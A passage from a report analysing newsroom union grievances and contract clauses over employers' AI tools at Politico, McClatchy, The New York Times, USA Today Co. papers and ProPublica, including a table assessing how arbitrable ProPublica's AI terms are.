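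The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. Most public information about the decision comes from NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). It reports that the arbitrator found Politico had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that AI would clearly win if speed mattered more than accuracy and accountability, but that, as Politico had used it, AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output."

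That last finding may carry less weight in later disputes, because it depends on how badly two particular products performed in 2024 and 2025, and a newer model would make fewer mistakes. The finding on notice doesn't depend on accuracy, since Politico would have owed the union 60 days' notice even if every summary had been perfect.

The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild-CWA, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The announcement doesn't mention any money or specify what the arbitrator had ordered. It dates the first grievances over both tools to August 2024, but Report-Builder didn't exist then, so those grievances must have been about Live Summaries.

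This was a big win for the union, and probably more than a strict reading of the notice clause required. An arbitrator might have told Politico only to give notice and bargain, and then it could have relaunched the same products. The union's account doesn't suggest that Politico gave up the right to introduce other AI tools, as long as it follows the procedure. Politico's parent company, Axel Springer, is unlikely to lose interest in AI. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, told staff in 2025 that companies that failed to use AI extensively would disappear.

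The union called the ruling a precedent, but an arbitrator's decision binds only the parties to that contract. Another arbitrator might find this ruling persuasive, particularly on the claim that a product built by engineers is outside the newsroom.

### McClatchy's rewriting tool

In early 2026 McClatchy began rolling out its "content scaling agent," which runs on Anthropic's Claude. An editor gives it a published article, and it produces shorter or longer versions, versions for particular audiences, or a script for a short video. It can also combine several articles into a roundup. Sacramento Bee reporter Ariane Lange said in TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* that management promoted it as a way to increase traffic and productivity. According to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, McClatchy was trying to make up for a $34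 million drop in revenue.

The tool reworked one feature about a Tacoma man who takes his golden retriever along in a motorcycle sidecar. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at The News Tribune, found the new version a few weeks after her colleague's original ran. It was "choppy and charmless" and no longer carried the colleague's byline, according to a Northwest Labor Press story quoted in Phillips's *AI, meet CBA*. Sherred sent it to coworkers, who only later learned that the tool had produced it.

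Unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee, the Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman filed grievances, as did the Washington State News Guild, which covers several papers. They alleged that McClatchy had broken contract provisions requiring advance notice of major technological changes, CJR reported.

McClatchy did not respond to CJR's questions, and its answer to the grievances isn't public. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes a meeting in which vice president Eric Nelson pitched the tool to staff as "a powerful addition to our toolbox." McClatchy could likewise argue that the software only adds to the tools staff already have, so it isn't a major change. The unions would reply that software that rewrites a reporter's article and republishes it under a new headline is major by any ordinary meaning of the word. The unions have the better argument, but the word "major"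 leaves the company room to dispute it.

Reporters at the Bee ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, and by April they were withholding their names from the tool's stories without having to wait for an arbitrator's ruling. Those stories instead named the editor and said that AI had assisted. At the Centre Daily Times, which then had no union, such stories carried the line "Reporting by," the reporter's name, and a note about AI assistance. That paper first used a generic AI byline, and McClatchy switched to real names in February, according to NewsGuild-CWA.

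Readers of two papers with the same owner and software got different information, depending on the union contract. Both labels disclosed the AI, but only the Centre Daily Times told readers who had done the reporting. At a training session, Kathy Vetter of McClatchy defended using reporters' names, saying it "hurts my heart" to give AI the credit. Her point has some merit, since part of the complaint in Tacoma was that the reporter's byline had disappeared. But the objection shared by Tacoma and Sacramento was that nobody had asked the reporter.

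The unions have made some progress since April, though not through the grievances. In late May, after a year of negotiations with McClatchy, journalists at four Washington papers and the Idaho Statesman held a one-day strike over pay, AI and pressure to produce clickbait, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026). CJR reported that in the Idaho talks, McClatchy agreed to draft language that bars generative AI from newsgathering, such as interviewing sources or requesting public records. That language wouldn't restrict the content scaling agent, which is used after a human has gathered the news.

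### Monitoring at the Times and a chatbot in Ohio

On May 27, 2026, the NewsGuild of New York accused The New York Times of using AI to "monitor and surveil the performance" of its unionized tech workers, in breach of their contract. The union would have difficulty basing this claim on the provision for an AI committee, because the committee's only job is to discuss generative AI. It would need another provision, perhaps one on monitoring, performance reviews or discipline.

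A month before the accusation, a Times spokesperson told CJR that the company had "industry-leading protections" to ensure ethical and transparent use of AI. The spokesperson was discussing the newsroom's contract talks, not the alleged monitoring.

The byline protest in Ohio began on October 28 at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, both owned by USA Today Co. The company had added DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarizes the papers' coverage, to their websites. According to the NewsGuild, the chatbot had recently replaced a murder suspect's name with the name of the reporter covering the case. The protest lasted 14 days and included the November election, when more people than usual would be reading local news.

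Unit chair Tawney Beans said staff had a right to withhold bylines "for reasons of journalistic integrity." The union also said the DeeperDive chatbot broke USA Today Co.'s rule that a human must be involved before the company publishes computer-generated content. The union's announcement includes no reply from the company, which could say that it never meant the rule to cover chatbots, whose answers nobody can edit in advance.

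The staff could act directly on only one of their two complaints. They could use their byline right that morning, but they could only demand that the company comply with its AI rule and ask readers to sign a petition.

### What makes a clause enforceable?

The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections* lists three priorities for an AI clause: protecting union members' work, defining the scope of AI, and requiring members to oversee what it produces. The disputes at Politico and McClatchy suggest that whether a clause holds also depends on procedural terms such as deadlines and remedies.

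AI clauses are much easier to enforce when they require the employer to do something specific by a specific date. An arbitrator could decide whether Politico had given 60 days' notice without judging how journalism should use AI. A duty to use AI "responsibly" would have led to a much longer argument. A notice clause also spares the union from having to prove that federal law requires bargaining over AI, a question that is still unsettled.

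The definition of AI has to cover products that don't exist yet and departments outside the newsroom. Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who has compiled technology provisions from more than 500 union contracts, told the newsletter Technically that the provisions are becoming more specific and more closely tied to particular systems. A rule about a named system is easy to enforce, but the employer can escape it by buying a different one. Ziff Davis's labeling clause avoids this problem by applying whenever the company uses AI to "create, curate, or modify" any content, even in part, in a publication that carries union members' bylines. That would cover Live Summaries, McClatchy's rewrites and probably DeeperDive, regardless of who built them.

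A union also can't challenge a tool it doesn't know about. The sidecar story came to light because a reporter happened to read it. Internal software is harder to spot, and employees may never learn that an AI system is scoring their work or that management is testing one that could do their jobs. Many contracts give a union only a few weeks to file a grievance after it learns, or should have learned, of a violation. The Ziff Davis subcommittee receives advance notice of planned AI uses, according to CWA, which makes it more useful than a committee that waits for management to raise them.

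An arbitrator must also be able to enforce the clause. Some contracts exclude certain subjects from arbitration, and an employer's own policy usually isn't part of the contract. If a contract doesn't cover AI, management usually chooses the tools. The Washington Post contract that Espinosa quoted, for example, generally leaves the "manner and means of operation and production" to the company.

An employer usually doesn't have to arbitrate disputes that arise after a contract expires, even though most working conditions stay in place while the parties negotiate the next one. An AI clause may therefore be hardest to enforce during long renewal negotiations.

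The remedy is the weakest part of most AI clauses. An arbitrator can order an employer that fires someone without cause to restore the job and the lost pay, as the Post had to do for Karen Attiah. But it is hard to say what anyone lost when an employer launches a chatbot without notice. Suppose Report-Builder brought in a hypothetical $30,000 a month. Politico would have earned $420,000 in the 14 months between the tool's launch and the announcement that it would close, and would have kept all of it after closing the tool. An employer expecting this might rationally skip the notice and accept an eventual loss in arbitration.

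Unions could fix this by negotiating a penalty in advance, such as a fixed payment to each member for every month an employer uses a tool without notice. A rule requiring the employer to suspend the tool until it has given notice and bargained would be even better, because it would remove most of the benefit of breaking the clause. Employers would resist both, and a suspension could be unfair if the union's complaint turned out to be weak. Holding an arbitration hearing within 30 days would reduce that problem.

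By this standard the byline clause is surprisingly good, although it protects very little. Reporters can take their names off a story immediately, and the company has to file a complaint if it objects.

None of these disputes tested a promise not to replace people with AI. Politico's contract has protections against replacement, according to Reiber, but the PEN Guild won its case on notice and oversight, where violations were easier to prove. Such promises are new, and an employer that signed one may wait a while before risking a case. How an arbitrator would handle a layoff with several causes, AI among them, is still mostly guesswork.

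### Would ProPublica's terms hold up?

ProPublica's AI terms, as the union summarized them, are broad in scope. They require a policy that commits ProPublica to human involvement in implementing "any AI tools," a phrase that isn't limited to generative AI or to the newsroom. Management would have trouble arguing, as Politico did, that the terms don't cover a tool built by its product team.

They are weaker in every other respect. The summary mentions no notice period, no duty to bargain over new tools and no penalty. The table assumes that the contract provides for arbitration and contains no stronger AI terms than the union has reported.

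| What ProPublica might do | Could the Guild win an arbitration? |
|---|---|
| Abolish its AI policy | Yes, because the contract requires one |
| Remove transparency or human involvement from the policy | Very likely, because the policy must include both |
| Keep the policy but break it in a particular story | Only if the contract also requires ProPublica to follow it |
| Never convene the AI committee | Very likely |
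| Buy a tool without telling the committee | Uncertain, because "a say" may or may not mean a say beforehand |
| Buy a tool the committee opposed | Probably not |
| Give a retired copy editor's work to AI | Probably not |

The Guild could probably keep the policy and the committee in existence, but whether either affects a particular decision would depend largely on management's goodwill.

Suppose ProPublica launched a chatbot that answered readers' questions about its databases, with nobody checking the answers. Under Politico's contract, the union could win by showing that the launch materially affected its members' duties and that the union got no notice. At ProPublica, the Guild would have to argue that a launch without consultation denied its members a say, or that the chatbot lacked human involvement. Management could answer that humans were involved in implementing the chatbot because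 its engineers designed and tested it. An arbitrator might well accept that. Politico's phrase "human oversight" is stronger because it suggests that somebody is watching what the tool produces.

The history of the talks would also weaken the Guild's case. When contract language is vague, arbitrators often look at what each side proposed, and they are reluctant to give a union something it asked for in bargaining and didn't get. The Guild had asked for continuing negotiations over AI. If it dropped that demand to reach a deal, management could use this as evidence that "a say" means less than that.

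Arbitrators also look at how the parties have behaved under a vague clause, so the committee's early habits could matter a good deal. If ProPublica spends two years bringing every new AI tool to the committee before buying it, the Guild will have a much better argument that the contract requires the practice to continue. The union members on the committee would be wise to ask for it at the first meeting and to keep minutes.
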